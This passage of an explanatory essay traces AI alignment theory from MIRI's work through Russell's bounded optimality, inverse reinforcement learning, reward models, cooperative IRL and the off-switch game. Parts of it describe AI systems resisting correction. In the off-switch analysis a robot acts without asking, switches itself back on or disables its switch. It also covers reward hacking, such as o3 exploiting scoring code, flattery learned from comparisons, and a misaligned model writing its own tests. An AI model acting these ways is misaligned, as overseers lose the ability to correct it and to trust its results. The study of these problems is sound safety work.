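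MIRI's own leaders also lost confidence in its research. In December 2020, MIRI announced that a newer line of research, begun in 2017 and kept mostly private, had largely failed, and that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024, MIRI gave priority to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement was about timing and did not affect the mathematical results.

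### Trust between versions of an agent

A few researchers continue the mathematical work. Demski and colleagues start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They say that one version of an agent trusts another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second.

Their simplest theorem covers Dai's later theory, in which the agent chooses a complete policy. The theorem assumes the world is "fair", meaning that rewards depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. Suppose a robot plans to rewire itself with a soldering iron and then behave differently. It could instead pretend to use the iron and still change its behavior. Since the two plans look identical from outside, they earn the same reward, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

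Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself. They also prove a theorem for Dai's first theory, where the agent makes each choice separately, but only by assuming that coordination failures like the one with the red and green buttons don't happen. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their model treats every self-modification as certain to work, so the theorems cover an agent's motive for changing itself but not the accidental errors that made Yudkowsky want proof.

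They hope similar theorems will eventually show when people can trust an AI and when an AI would let people correct it, but they say the theory is still far from giving practical advice.

Self-improvement has so far involved far fewer rewrites than Yudkowsky imagined. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which each AI helps to create the next, even if people still do almost all the work. If a company trains ten generations this way, and each has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 90% chance of surviving. But the risks may not be independent, because a model whose goal is already wrong could help to train its successor and write the tests meant to detect the fault.

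## Russell's work of the 1990s on rational agents and inferred goals

Yudkowsky wanted proof that a machine would keep its goal while it rewrote itself. Russell had also looked for proofs, in the early 1990s, but his were about how well a machine pursues a goal its designer has already chosen. By 1998 he had turned to the reverse problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. He later used this approach to avoid assuming that the goal is given in advance.

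### The best program a machine can run

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time, and the environment changes in the meantime. A chess program could find the right move by searching every line of play to the end, but this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time.

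I. J. Good had suggested in 1971 that an agent should count the cost of its own deliberation. But an agent that looks for the best thing to think about is already thinking, and this problem is often harder than the original one. Russell and Devika Subramanian, a computer scientist at Cornell, avoided the regress by asking which program the designer should install. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one gets the best average results against a given set of opponents under tournament rules. That program is *bounded-optimal*:

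l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here *M* is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments it might face, each with a probability. V is the expected utility when *M* runs program *l* in those environments, and "argmax" means the program that makes V largest. The definition of perfect rationality has the same form but takes the maximum over every conceivable way of responding to events, including responses that no program on *M* could produce in time.

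The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had already used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. The economist Herbert Simon had argued much earlier that real decision-makers have limited time and settle for an option that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian thought Simon's account described people and firms well but gave designers no general method for choosing a program.

### The mail sorter

Their example was a machine that reads zip codes and sorts letters into bins. It uses neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to act on the best answer it has so far or send the current letter to a reject bin. It scores 1 for the correct bin, 0 for a wrong bin, and something in between for a rejection.

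If the designer knows exactly when the next letter will come, the best program is the most accurate network that finishes in time. When letters arrive at random, running several networks in turn can be better. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and rejection is worth nothing. A quick network takes two seconds and is right half the time, and a slow one takes five seconds and is right 90% of the time.

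- Quick network only: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- Slow network only: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Quick network, then slow network: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.52

With both networks, the machine has the quick answer ready from the second second to the seventh, and the slow answer after that.

Russell and Subramanian proved that a fairly short calculation finds the best sequence, and illustrated this with a simulation of 40 networks of different speeds. At the most productive setting, about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. It also handled irregular arrivals better. The networks were imaginary and their accuracies came from a formula, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method would work on real mail.

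A designer may not know how often letters will arrive. Russell and Subramanian showed that a single program can still do as well as the best program for the actual deadline if its machine is four times as fast. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on. If the next letter arrives after five seconds, the fast machine has done twenty seconds' worth of work. The programs for one, two, four and eight seconds need only fifteen in total, so the machine already has an answer at least as good as any five-second program could give on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian defined a weaker standard of this kind, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, that ignores constant differences in speed, and expected it to be more useful than the strict version for complicated agents.

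### What "provably" left out

"Provably" in the paper's title means the designer can prove that no other program in the class under study would have a higher expected score. The designer must first specify the environment, the machine and the utility function. Russell and Subramanian described the utility function as "external to the agent and its environment". It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain a representation of the function.

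They concluded that a theorem of this kind leads to an agent "whose actual behaviour is desirable". This is true only if the designer has written down the right utility function. In the mail sorter, the method leaves out any network whose accuracy is lower than the value of rejecting a letter. If the post office sets that value at 0.2, the machine may act on a network that is right only 30% of the time. If the letters contain hospital test results, and sending one to the wrong address is far worse than delaying it, the right value might be 0.95. The program would still be provably optimal for 0.2.

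Russell and Subramanian also came close to Yudkowsky's problem of self-modification when they noted that a learning agent on a small machine might have to "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete". They did not ask whether the agent would keep its purpose when it did so. The question hardly arises in their framework, because the purpose is the designer's.

Russell and Subramanian said their view of AI as the study of bounded optimality might or might not last. Engineers did not go on to build powerful AI by proving theorems about bounded optimality. However, training a neural network is loosely a search for the best-scoring program that a given amount of hardware can run, so bounded optimality describes current practice better than perfect rationality does. It has the same weakness as perfect rationality, because a program that scores well is useful only if the score measures the right thing.

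### How the textbook treated success

Russell wrote his textbook because the existing ones covered language, search and game playing as separate subjects. He and Norvig presented them all as rational decision-making under different assumptions. Search methods, for example, suit a fully visible, predictable world with only one agent.

The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in late 1994 but dated 1995, closes with a section called "What if we do succeed?" The question comes from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young man unsettles a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell remembers the picture at that time as "fairly balanced", with enormous possible benefits set against mass unemployment and the problem of control.

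The second edition, in 2003, added a section on the ethics and risks of AI, which listed six dangers, from people losing their jobs to the end of the human race. The third, in 2009, cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and Omohundro's on the drives of AI systems. It also identified the utility function as a source of risk. A machine that aims to minimise human suffering, for instance, might decide to end the human race, because people will always suffer.

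Russell says that in 1994 he had no explanation of why people would fail to control such machines, and that example provides one. The framework of the first edition already implied it, but the book was mainly about how to build agents that maximise a function well, and a reader could finish it without seeing the choice of function as a hard problem.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function and the program learns how to behave. In IRL, an observer sees an agent's behaviour and tries to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. In Russell's statement of the problem, which Fischer reproduces in *Inverse Reinforcement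 Learning*, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its surroundings and its body.

Russell and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, presented methods for solving this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They gave two reasons for the work. The scientific reason was to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A bee may weigh a flower's nectar against its distance and the danger from predators, and a biologist cannot know in advance how much each factor matters to the bee.

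The other reason was to let machines learn skills from experts. A designer who wants a car to drive well would otherwise have to list everything that matters and decide, for example, how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to run a stop sign. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". It is transferable because the goal of arriving without hitting anyone still applies on a different road, where copied steering movements would be useless.

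### The condition that a reward must meet

Ng and Russell first asked which reward functions fit the observed behaviour. They assumed that the observer knows what the agent does in every state and that it always acts optimally. To simplify the notation, they relabelled the actions so that the agent's choice in each state is called a₁. Its behaviour is then optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*:

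(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

- R is the list of rewards, one for each state.
- P_a is a table of probabilities. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the chance of moving from state *i* to state *j* after action *a*. P_a₁ is the same table for the agent's own choices.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now.
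- I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and the power −1 means the matrix inverse.
- "≥ 0" means that every entry in the resulting list is zero or more.

Let V be the list of the states' values, where a state's value is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there. This equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP_a₁V, which gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. The formula therefore requires P_a₁V to be at least as large as P_aV, which means that the agent's own action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

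For example, suppose a person can be in room A or room B and can move to either at each step. They always go to B and stay there, and γ is 0.9.

- Staying in B forever is worth R_B × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10R_B.
- Starting in A and then moving to B is worth R_A + 0.9 × 10R_B = R_A + 9R_B.
- Going to B is optimal if 10R_B ≥ R_A + 9R_B, which simplifies to R_B ≥ R_A.

The behaviour shows only that B is at least as rewarding as A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit, but so do −5 and −4, which would describe someone who dislikes both rooms. Zero for both also fits, since someone who cares about neither room could still go to B.

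### Choosing one answer by linear programming

Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy*. Requiring the observed behaviour to be the only optimal behaviour would rule out a reward of zero everywhere. But as Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, it would still allow rewards extremely close to zero, such as 0 for A and 0.000001 for B in the example.

Instead, they added two preferences. A good reward function should make the agent's choice clearly better than the next-best one, and it should be simple, meaning that most of its entries are zero or small. They looked for the rewards that maximise:

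Σᵢ min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

The sum runs over the states, P_a(i) is row *i* of the table, and the minimum selects the best alternative to the agent's choice. ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the rewards, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily to penalise them. The rewards must also satisfy the earlier condition and stay within a fixed maximum size. This is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that computers can solve efficiently.

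In the two-room example, with a maximum reward size of 1, the quantity to maximise is 2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|). If λ is below 2, the solution is −1 for A and 1 for B. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs any gain and both rewards are zero. Ng and Russell suggested using a λ just below such a threshold, to get the simplest answer that is not zero everywhere. In this example, the resulting rewards imply that the person dislikes room A as much as they like room B. That result comes from the criteria built into the method, since nothing in the person's behaviour shows any dislike of A.

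For problems with too many states to list, Ng and Russell described each state by a few features and made the reward a weighted sum of these, so the program only had to find the weights. If the observer has only some recorded examples of behaviour, the method starts with a random alternative and finds weights under which the expert's behaviour earns more reward. It then works out the best behaviour for those weights, adds this to the list of alternatives, and repeats. Ron Parr, who had helped with the mathematics of the mail sorter and is now at Brown University, calls this version "not very practical/efficient but still important first step" in *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024).

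### The grid and the car

Ng and Russell tried their methods on small simulated problems in which they knew the true reward. Shaz-5 describes three of these problems in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a programmer's reconstruction of this work.

In the first problem, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares from the bottom left to the top right. It chooses one of four directions, but 30% of the time it moves at random. Only the final square carries a reward. Ng and Russell found that raising the penalty λ made the recovered reward simpler. Shaz-5's version came close to the true reward.

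In the mountain-car problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it arrives. The method could use only the car's position, represented by 26 overlapping bell-shaped curves. Shaz-5 reports that the recovered reward had the right general structure. The last problem was a continuous version of the grid. The method had only sample journeys to work from, and it again found reasonable rewards.

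These results show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold. The agents behaved optimally or nearly so, and 24 of the 25 squares in the grid had a reward of zero, the kind of answer the penalty favours. A person's goals are unlikely to be so sparse, and nobody can look up the true rewards to check the result.

### Later attempts to remove the ambiguity

Some researchers avoided the problem by not trying to find the true reward. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed how a machine could match an expert's performance without knowing how the expert weighs each feature. Suppose a driver cares about journey time, lane changes and collisions. If a machine's average discounted totals for all three equal the driver's, it earns the same reward whatever the weights are. This method works well for copying a skill, but it reveals little about what the driver would want in situations where copying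 doesn't help.

Ramachandran and Amir used probability instead in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their method gives each possible reward function a probability, starting from prior knowledge and updating on the expert's actions. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a person prefers room B or is indifferent. Someone who prefers B goes there 90% of the time, and someone indifferent goes there half the time. After five visits to B in a row, the probability that the person prefers B is:

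0.9⁵ ÷ (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) ≈ 95%

This deals with the possibility that all rewards are zero, because indifferent people would not be so consistent. But the data still cannot distinguish rewards of 0 and 1 from rewards of −5 and −4, because both pairs predict the same visits.

Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, also allows for mistakes. It assumes that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward, so an option worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. Parr asks his students whether this assumption is reasonable. It fits someone whose mistakes are random and rarely serious, but not someone who makes the same serious mistake every day.

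More varied observations also help. If a third room worth 0 opens, a person with rewards of 0 and 1 will stay in B, and a person with rewards of −5 and −4 will leave. Amin, Jiang and Singh built a method around this idea in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A machine acts for someone in a series of tasks, and whenever it surprises them by doing worse than they would have done, they show it what they wanted. The method aims to keep the number of surprises low.

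Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. If every reward in every room rises by 10, no choice changes, so a machine doesn't need to determine which version is true. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave the best behaviour the same, and so how much ambiguity is acceptable for a given use. It also notes that researchers commonly add assumptions until only one answer remains. That answer may still be wrong, as the invented dislike of room A showed.

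The problem remains open. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls IRL "ill-posed" and narrows the possible rewards by assuming that the true reward has a simple structure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrations instead of assuming a perfect expert. Each demonstration can only shrink the set of possible rewards. The paper tests the method in a grid world and in language model training.

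### Goals or mistakes?

Human behaviour is harder to interpret because people do not act optimally. Evans, who studies models of human decisions, and a co-author say that an observer must infer people's beliefs as well as their preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it holds the diamond. An observer who assumes that Fred knows what is in the box would conclude that he wants an empty box.

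Impatience can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose someone values cake at 1 and good health at 2, but counts tomorrow's rewards at 0.4 of today's. They choose cake today over health tomorrow, because 1 is more than 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A machine that assumes they care equally about both days will infer that they value cake at least as much as health. If it can later provide either one immediately, it may bring cake, although the person would rather have health. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that even a slightly wrong discount factor can cause errors. For a broad class of models, some reward functions that produce identical behaviour in the person require different behaviour from the machine.

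Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that one cannot learn the person's goals and mistakes together by looking for the simplest account of both. They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns rewards into actions, including any biases. At least three such pairs fit the person who always goes to room B.

- They prefer B and plan perfectly.
- They prefer A and always do the opposite of what would get it.
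- They have no preferences and simply walk to B.

All three predict the same behaviour, so more observations of it can't distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd pairs like these are always nearly as simple as the simplest explanation. They also argued that the true explanation of a human being is probably more complicated, because it has to identify the person's mistakes as well as describe their behaviour.

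Despite this result, people infer goals constantly by relying on assumptions about how humans think, such as that someone who burns their hand did not want to. A machine's designers would have to supply such assumptions, and could get them wrong.

Russell's work on bounded optimality suggests one source for them. He says that many researchers now explain apparent human irrationality as the result of a program that suits the brain's limited hardware. If so, knowing the limits would help separate what a person wants from what they fail to work out. For example, a chess player who misses a win twelve moves ahead was not trying to lose. But Russell adds that the explanation works "if you make enough assumptions", and nobody has a complete account of the brain's limits.

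### Learned rewards in current training

Developers of language models now use learned rewards on a large scale, though they mostly ask people to judge behaviour rather than demonstrate it. According to Stanford University's course on deep reinforcement learning, people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. They can also judge things they could not do themselves, such as a backflip.

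In the usual method, a person compares two answers, and the developers train a *reward model* to predict the choice. If the reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. For mathematics and coding, developers often use a checking program instead of a reward model.

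Training a reward model on human comparisons uses IRL's basic idea of inferring a reward from choices, and it shares the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If people tend to choose the more flattering of two answers, the reward model learns to score flattering answers higher. The comparisons alone cannot show whether people want flattery or choose it by mistake.

A model trained against a learned reward can also exploit errors in that reward, much as OpenAI's o3 exploited its scoring code. A biologist studying bees does not face this danger, because the bees do not change to suit the theory. The Stanford course advises developers to keep updating the learned reward with examples of the trained system's own behaviour, so that the reward stops favouring such exploits. This requires people to recognise each exploit, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than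 they are.

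## Provably beneficial AI: what Russell built on this work

By the mid-2010s Russell had decided that it was a mistake to build machines to maximise a fixed objective, whether learned from people or written by hand. He wanted machines to stay unsure of the goal, so they would have a reason to listen to people. He calls this programme "provably beneficial AI", although its theorems so far concern simple games between one person and one robot.

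### How Russell came to the control problem

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book for general readers, Russell writes that by 2013 he had come to think superhuman AI might be the most important question facing humanity. That November he presented the idea to an audience of mostly retired people at an art museum in south London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, a cure for ageing and a visit from aliens, and chose superintelligent AI because it could prevent physical catastrophes and might make the other advances possible.

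This gave Russell a reason to worry but no remedy. *AI and Uncertainty* traces his remedy to a winter evening in 2014, when he was on sabbatical in Paris and taking the Metro to a choir rehearsal. He was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He told de Quetteville in *Will AI rule the world?* that it occurred to him that the purpose of AI should be to improve human experience, and then that an AI does not know what good human experience is.

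By mid-2015 Russell was lecturing on how to contain an AI and align its values with people's, according to Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015). He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. In slides from January 2017, Russell (2017) called for AI research as a whole to turn towards "provably beneficial systems".

### The case against fixed objectives

Russell uses "the standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. Slides by Russell (2019) include the first three editions of his own textbook among the works that assume someone gives the machine its objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he traces the model's error to researchers applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. By that definition, people are intelligent insofar as they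 choose actions likely to further their own aims. But machines, unlike people, are not entitled to pursue their own objectives. Russell proposes instead that a machine is *beneficial* to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve our objectives.

In a podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell gave the physicist Sean Carroll an example of what can go wrong. Someone tells a machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and it gets rid of the people who produce the gas. If its owner forbids killing, it spends decades using social media to persuade everyone not to have children. As with Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, the machine can obey each added rule and still reach its goal in a disastrous way.

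Russell thinks simple systems already do harm in this way. He argues that programs which choose posts to maximise clicks learn to change their users' views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. The mechanism is plausible, but the source he cites for it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a magazine article he co-wrote. He writes there that this may be adding to polarisation and extremism, while de Quetteville quotes a stronger claim, that the consequences include "the resurgence of fascism".

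He proposes three principles for machines of a different kind:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

The 2017 version of the principles used "values" where later versions use "preferences". Russell uses "preferences" as economists do, to cover everything people care about in the future, including what happens to others. Designers are supposed to build the principles into the problem that the machine solves. Russell told de Quetteville that they are not laws for robots to obey.

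A machine's uncertainty about what people want affects what it does only if it can get more evidence before acting. Suppose a gardening robot thinks its owner is equally likely to value a new hedge at +4 or −2. If it can learn nothing more, it takes the average, +1, and plants the hedge, just as it would if it were certain of +1. Russell's design therefore depends on people continuing to give the machine information while it runs.

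### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues turned the principles into a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper addresses two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If a robot infers the reward function of a person who wants coffee and adopts it as its own, the robot will try to get coffee for itself. IRL also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee quickly, as someone might when alone, is a poor way to teach a robot to make it.

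Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The letter θ (theta) stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. At each step both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here *s* is the state, and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot. Each player tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Because both receive the same reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching the robot, without anyone having to program either behaviour separately.

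Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot begins by treating every value of θ as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human slightly prefers staples.

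- If the human ignores the robot and makes two staples, the robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 more. The total is 92 × 0.51 = 46.9.
- If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each. The total is 51 × 0.49 + 51 × 0.51 = 51.

Giving up 0.02 on the first two items leaves the human about 4 better off. In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach a robot that expects an expert.

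In the same example, the robot also has a reason to ask questions. If it has to choose before seeing anything, its best option is 50 of each, worth 50. If it could ask a question that revealed θ exactly, its expected payoff would be about 67.8, so the question is worth asking if doing so lowers the payoff by less than about 17.8. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), an incentive to ask questions first appears among the properties of the best solutions.

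Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation with 500 random reward functions, in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid. When the human acted as an expert, it went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. The robot later performed better on its own if the human had instead taught it by visiting other rewarding places too. The robot learned most when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational, because many different preferences would lead a perfectly rational human along the same route.

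The calculation of the best strategies assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". For example, a person who makes one paperclip and one staple out of habit would teach the robot something false.

### The off-switch game

The same team then asked whether such a robot would let people turn it off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason not to, since, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

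Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Being switched off is worth 0.

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot waits, because the human will stop the plan only if it is bad. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. A good plan then goes ahead 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so waiting is worth:

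0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 1.8

Waiting is still the best choice, but this changes if the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Human's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 30% | 8.5 | 0 | 6.35 |

In the last row, the robot no longer asks the human. With a 30% error rate, it waits for the human only if its confidence is between about 46% and 82%. It switches itself off if its confidence is lower and acts without asking if it is higher.

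### What the theorems prove

Let U be the plan's value to the human. The main theorem assumes that the robot cares only about U, that the human allows the plan exactly when U is zero or more, and that waiting costs nothing. Under these assumptions, waiting is never worse than the other choices. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative. Its advantage over the next-best choice is the smaller of two quantities:

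- the chance that the plan is good times its average benefit if good, here 0.6 × 10 = 6
- the chance that it is bad times its average harm if bad, here 0.4 × 20 = 8

The advantage is therefore 6, as in the first calculation. The theorem doesn't require the robot to be very uncertain. With a perfect judge, even the robot that is 95% confident gains 1 by waiting.

A second theorem allows for human error, but assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then:

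Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as U increases. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done otherwise. The robot gains by waiting when it is uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow the plan's real value. It loses more by waiting when it expects a large benefit or harm from the plan and the human often overrules it. If the switch went off at random, π′ would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by leaving it alone.

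Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified was less useful, especially when it had more plans to choose from.

### A wrong model of the human

The robot's decision to wait depends on how often it *thinks* the human errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore people, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But to a superintelligence, an adult's judgement might look much like a toddler's. Even a perfectly rational adult would make mistakes by the robot's standards if the robot knew important facts that the adult did not.

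A mistaken estimate of human error can also lead a robot to dismiss a correct warning. Suppose it is 95% sure that a plan is good and wrongly believes that the human errs 30% of the time. The human tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence falls only to:

(0.95 × 0.3) ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 89%

At 89%, the plan still has an expected value of about 6.7, so a robot that could switch itself back on would do so. If the human in fact never errs, doing so would cause a loss of 20. The theorem does not cover this case because the human's decision is final in the game.

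Critics of the second theorem have improved the mathematics without removing this dependence. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and the original model of human error unrealistic. It treats the human as a rational player whose utility function varies at random, which makes it possible to calculate the robot's best action for any beliefs it might have. But that action will be good for the human only if those beliefs are right.

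### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A robot that knew U exactly would gain nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky had recognised the same limit in his 2001 design, in which a superintelligence that could predict its programmers' objections would learn nothing from hearing them.

Carroll asked Russell whether such systems would become harder to persuade as they aged. Russell agreed that in a sense they would, but thought it very unlikely that a machine could ever learn all of our preferences. Nobody has recorded what colour people would like the sky to be, for instance, because nobody has been able to change it. People are also unsure of their own preferences. Russell has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear, so he doesn't know whether he would like it.

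He added that a machine which updates its beliefs correctly becomes certain only when it is right, provided it starts by giving some probability to every preference people might have. He called this condition "a tall order". If designers met it, the machine would stop asking people about their preferences only once it had identified them correctly.

This reply answers only part of the objection. A robot that is still uncertain has a reason to consult someone only if that person can reduce its uncertainty. Asking Russell whether he likes durian would tell a robot very little. It could let him taste some and stop if he disliked it, but nobody can safely try out an irreversible change. More data doesn't always lead to the truth either, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that different combinations of goals and mistakes can predict the same behaviour. A robot that cannot tell these combinations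 apart will average over them and act, like the gardening robot with its hedge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another gap in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot that is 60% confident could learn a plan's true value another way, such as by reading the human's private messages. Disabling the switch, learning the value, and acting only if the plan is good would be worth 6, compared with 1.8 for waiting for a human who errs 30% of the time. The robot would therefore disable the switch even though it had good intentions.

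### Inconsistent, changing and conflicting preferences

The games assume that the human has a utility function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. People sometimes break the axioms. Russell imagines a customer who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza a robot serves, the customer would rather have another. He argues that a machine can satisfy only the consistent part of someone's preferences. If the customer prefers any pizza to none, the robot should serve one of the three.

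*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a harder case, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no rate at which they would trade one for the other. A robot built on Russell's model would assume that such a rate exists and try to estimate it. The robot can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. This is a sound criticism of the mathematics. In practice, a designer could still have the robot leave such choices to the person, but the reason for doing so would have to come from outside the model.

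Preferences also change. Russell told Carroll that it is unclear whether a machine should serve someone's preferences today or the ones they will have tomorrow. Changing what people want might also be easier for a machine than giving them what they want now, which is his complaint about social media. He thinks the hardest conceptual part of his programme is probably the gap between real people and the stable, consistent human in the model.

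Adding a second person creates a different problem. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to its owner and −20 to a neighbour. A robot that serves only the owner will go ahead, and giving the owner an off switch won't help the neighbour. A robot that serves both equally must compare the owner's gain with the neighbour's loss, and philosophers and economists disagree about how. It must also decide how much weight to give someone who enjoys harming others. Russell lists these as open questions. In its notes to an interview with him, 80,000 Hours reports that he thinks the difficulties of learning preferences can be overcome, and suggests that conflicts between people and their AI agents may be harder to resolve.

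### From small worlds to large trained systems

When Carroll asked in 2020 whether anyone had built such machines, Russell said yes, "in tiny little worlds". One obstacle is the amount of calculation. To solve the 2016 game, a program had to consider every rule that links the human's possible preferences to actions. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the work exponentially in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the human already knows θ. Their method also did not assume that the human is perfectly rational. They could then solve larger games, in which the human still taught and the robot still interpreted the lessons correctly.

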